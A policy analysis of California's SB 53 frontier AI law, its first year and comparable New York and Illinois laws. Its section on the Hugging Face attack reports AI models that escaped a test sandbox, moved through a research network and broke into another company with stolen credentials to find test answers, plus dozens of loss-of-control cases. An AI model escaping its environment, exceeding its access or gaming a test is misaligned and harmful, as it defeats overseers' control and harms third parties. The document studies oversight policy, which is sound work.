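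The California Report fits this exception poorly. The governor requested it, but the working group describes it as the work of scholars acting independently, so a judge might doubt that it comes from a public office. The report mostly reviews other people's research instead of investigating events, and its recommendations are not factual findings.

Some of the report's sources are easier to admit as evidence than the report itself. A company's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent uses them against it, so California could use OpenAI's system card against OpenAI, though not so easily against xAI. For the rest, the state would probably do better to call one of the report's authors as an expert witness, whom the company's lawyers could question.

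## What the law's first year shows about the report

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so readers can now compare some of what Bommasani and colleagues expected with what happened. Judges reviewing a law ask whether the state had good enough reasons for it. Whether the law then did what its supporters expected is a separate question, and a closer reading of the report won't answer it.

### How to check a prediction after a law passes

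1. Write down what the report expected a rule to achieve, before looking at the results.
2. Choose a measure, and decide which results would count against the report.
3. Estimate what would have happened without the law.

The first step is awkward here because Bommasani and colleagues gave reasons for their recommendations but no figures or dates. A reader has to turn their expectations into something measurable, for example:

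| Expectation | Possible measure | What might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will disclose more about safety | New disclosures by companies that used to disclose little | Companies that already published safety frameworks would have continued |
| Incident reports will show the state what goes wrong | Share of serious incidents that the state first hears about through the reporting system | Victims and some developers would have gone public |
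| Protected whistleblowers will reveal hidden dangers | Employee reports that an investigation confirms | Some employees would have used the general whistleblower law or gone to the press |

The report also recommended a package of measures, and SB 53 leaves out the independent assessment that the report treated as essential. Because the full package has not been tried, neither the success nor the failure of SB 53 would show whether all of the report's advice was sound.

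The third step usually requires a comparison group. Suppose developers covered by a law raise their average transparency score from 40 to 55, while similar companies not covered rise from 30 to 40. The second group improved by 10 points without the law, so the best estimate of the law's effect is 5 points, not 15.

SB 53 has no good comparison group. It covers most of the leading American developers, and the EU regulates many of the same companies, so a rise in disclosure could be a response to European rules. Comparing developers with each other may work better, since a disclosure requirement should affect the least open ones, such as Meta and xAI, the most. Even that would be weak evidence, because both scored zero on risk mitigation in the 2025 transparency index, so any change in those scores would be an increase.

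### What OpenAI promised to publish

Anyone can check whether a developer complies with the public part of SB 53 by comparing the promises in its safety framework with what it publishes when it releases a model. The known disputes so far concern OpenAI.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had raised cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Fortune wrote that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars, but the law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, so a fine of millions would require several violations.

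In September, a watchdog called the Midas Project made the second accusation, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not done so for its newest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

A watchdog's accusation does not establish a violation, and no fine under SB 53 is publicly known. But these disputes show that a company's failure to publish a promised assessment, which before 2026 was only a broken promise, may now be illegal, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

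A rule of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. The finding doesn't show that SB 53 caused these changes, but it does mean that counting published frameworks is a poor measure of success, because a company with a weaker framework still counts as having one.

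### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important test of incident reporting came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software. By OpenAI's account, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through the company's research network and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, and broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods.

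The California Department of Justice later described the attack in a lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk describes conduct very like this, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have to report most kinds of incident listed in the law only if the incident hurt somebody or caused a catastrophe.

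Developers have to report a harmless incident only if a model deceives them, and not if it does so during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", as the law is quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. KQED took this exception to cover tests like OpenAI's. That reading may be too broad, since OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not an escape from its own sandbox. Even if the exception did not apply, the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the catastrophic risk had increased.

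Officials have given different answers about whether the attack was reportable. The state said it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reported that by December the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, was calling it unclear whether the attack or any other incident of the past year had been reportable. A company deciding whether to file a report would face the same uncertainty.

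This counts against the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to start with a narrow definition so that trivial reports would not hide serious ones. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That many reports would hardly have overwhelmed an emergency agency, and they would have been the kind of evidence about near misses that the report recommended that governments collect.

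In the report's defence, it recommended a narrow definition only as a starting point. Bauer-Kahan has now introduced a bill, AB 1, that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. If the bill passes, California will have started with a narrow definition and widened it later, much as the report advised, but the state will have missed at least a year of records.

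### How the state found out

The public learned of the attack first from Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July, and then from OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The largest known enforcement action over frontier AI safety in California therefore rests mainly on laws that long predate the California Report.

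OpenAI replied that the California attorney general's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). KQED found in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any containment failures, so if the problem is as common as OpenAI says, the public record is badly incomplete.

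The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, it is a good argument for requiring companies to report such incidents as they happen, because even subpoenas issued afterwards produced little information.

These events have already changed policy. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

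The state's Government Operations Agency released a second expert-advised report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, that developers undergo independent testing throughout training and use, and that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposes power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The governor's office cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments to justify these proposals.

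As far as outsiders can tell, the evidence that persuaded the governor came from a hacked company, voluntary disclosures and an investigation under other laws. SB 53's reporting system was supposed to supply such evidence, but it is not known to have supplied any of it.

The attack does not show that a stronger version of SB 53 would have prevented it. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and the audits in the July 2025 bill would have checked for roughly that. But those audits would not have started until 2030, so their removal cannot explain what happened in 2026.

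### What outsiders cannot see

Developers and members of the public report incidents through a confidential portal, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law exempts the incident reports, the summaries, and employees' whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from public-records requests, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

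No official has published a count of the incident reports, so the number could be zero or several dozen. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Some officials may therefore know far more than journalists and researchers, and the reporting system may have been more useful than it looks.

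There are good reasons for some secrecy. An incident report might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and companies may write more frankly if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read their reports. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the law works.

Even a published count would be hard to interpret. It is roughly the product of four quantities:

reports = incidents × share the developer notices × share that meets the definition × share it reports

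Suppose developers have 80 incidents, notice 60 of them, and find that 3 of the 60 meet the legal definition. If they obey the law perfectly, the state receives 3 reports. If it receives 6 the next year, the models may have become more dangerous, or developers may have become better at noticing incidents. Unnoticed incidents are a real concern because the 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI says it did not discover its own attack on Hugging Face until the victim told it.

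### Four reports due in January

The first official reports from state bodies under SB 53 are due on 1 January 2027. The description of their contents below is based on the summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Who reports | What it will show | What it will leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Combined, anonymous information about the critical incidents it has reviewed | Company names, trade secrets, and incidents outside the definition |
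| Attorney General | Combined, anonymous information about reports from protected employees | Concerns of employees the Act doesn't protect, and of people who stayed silent |
| Department of Technology | Whether the state should change who the law covers, and the recent evidence for doing so | Whether the law has made anyone safer |
| Government Operations Agency | A plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, if the Legislature has funded the work | Anything about developers' compliance |

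The first of these will be the most useful for judging the California Report, but it may contain very little. Few companies train frontier models, so if the office has reviewed only one or two incidents, it may be unable to describe them without identifying the companies involved. One year's figures also can't show a trend.

A low number in the Attorney General's report would be especially easy to misread as good news, because the Act's special protections cover only some employees. If few people qualify, few will report, even if there are many problems to report. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), published by the San Francisco Public Press, argued that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

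Legislators could make the figures much more informative by asking the Office of Emergency Services to publish how many reports it received as well as how many it reviewed, and how long developers took to discover each incident. The office could also list the incidents already in the news that developers did not have to report. None of this would require it to publish a company's secrets.

### The authors' own follow-up

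On 10 November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) to putting SB 53 into practice. They write that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now "serious, documented concerns". They defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and identify choices that California has to make early because they will shape how it manages risk for years. Officials must decide which companies to cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be, and how to sort incident reports so that the urgent ones get attention first.

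The last of these choices is easy to underrate. Reports are useful only if someone can recognise that a short description of a strange test result is more urgent than a long account of a minor fault. Commenters on the 2025 draft had already doubted that the state had the expertise to do this.

Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

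Three of the new guide's 13 authors also worked on the California Report: Ian Klaus, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, the guide's lead writer. Dawn Song, who also contributed to the California Report, advised on the guide. "Trust but verify" was the California Report's slogan, so they are partly assessing their own idea, and their continued support for it is not independent confirmation. Their criticism deserves more weight, because people who recommended a reporting system have little reason to exaggerate its gaps.

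Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, which supported SB 53, though a note says he finished his work on the guide while at Carnegie. He had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since January 2026, so the connection probably overlapped with the writing. These ties do not show that the guide favours the company, and he supported this approach to regulation before he had any known tie to Anthropic. Still, readers should look for someone without such ties who agrees with the guide that it is sensible to trust companies to design their own safety practices.

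Other contributors have also changed jobs. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and an adviser, Dean Ball, is at OpenAI. The field is so small that the people who understand a law best often go on to work for the agencies that enforce it or the companies that must follow it.

### A harsher reading from Stanford

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 against ten principles, on a scale that begins with 0 for absent, 1 for vague and 2 for partial alignment. The law gets a 2 for security, transparency and cooperation, a 1 for safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centred design, and a 0 for data stewardship and explainability. Its total is 11, and no principle scores above partial alignment.

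The total is not very informative. It gives every principle equal weight and penalises the law for omitting things outside its scope, such as making models explain their reasoning. California also regulates training data through a separate law, AB 2013. The analysis grades the law's text, not its results, so a badly enforced law could score well.

Stanford Law School's central objection is stronger. It argues that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, and that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". But Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims".

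The text mostly supports Stanford on this point. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the committee's long summary of the bill lists no power to inspect a model or demand the tests behind a company's risk summary. The Attorney General can penalise false statements, but only after someone discovers that they are false. The allegations against OpenAI fit this pattern. The state alleges that the company's agents were already escaping when it assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control.

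Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's modesty because it leaves room for experiments and bases rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is an argument about the law's design, since no official results exist to show that the law works. The Hugging Face attack is also a difficult case for the argument, because the risk was no longer hypothetical by then, yet the state thought OpenAI did not have to report the attack, mainly because the law is narrow.

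### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois now have laws similar to California's SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three states together because all have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 "inspired" the other two laws, and CalMatters reported that both states used it as a blueprint.

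New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, a few days before the final California Report came out and more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the bill in October, when MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in two large states might be harder for the federal government to override. Only the amendments she negotiated before signing it in December 2025 could have borrowed from California's law.

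The version she agreed to is close to SB 53 but stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. New York also planned an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, while California spreads the work across existing agencies. The law was agreed to start on 1 January 2027, so New York has no results yet.

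Illinois had enacted its law, SB 315, by October 2026.

Neither New York nor Illinois could have relied on official evidence that SB 53 worked. Hochul signed the RAISE Act before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois acted before California had published any official figures on incidents. The sponsors could cite research on the risks, the arguments in the California Report or the fact that California had acted. For evidence of the law's results, Illinois legislators might at most have seen news reports about California's early experience.

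Adoption elsewhere suggests that legislators in other states found the approach politically acceptable and expected companies to be able to comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, describes "signs of an emerging consensus" on safety frameworks. This is a consensus about what to pass. If three states adopt the same untested rule for the same reasons, their adoption does not test whether the rule works.

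The differences between the laws could eventually provide better evidence than the similarities. The same few companies will report to both states, so if New York receives 20 reports in a year and California receives 2, the gap will mostly reflect how each state defines an incident. It will be harder to tell whether either law changes how developers behave, because a company that builds a faster reporting system for New York will probably use it in California too.
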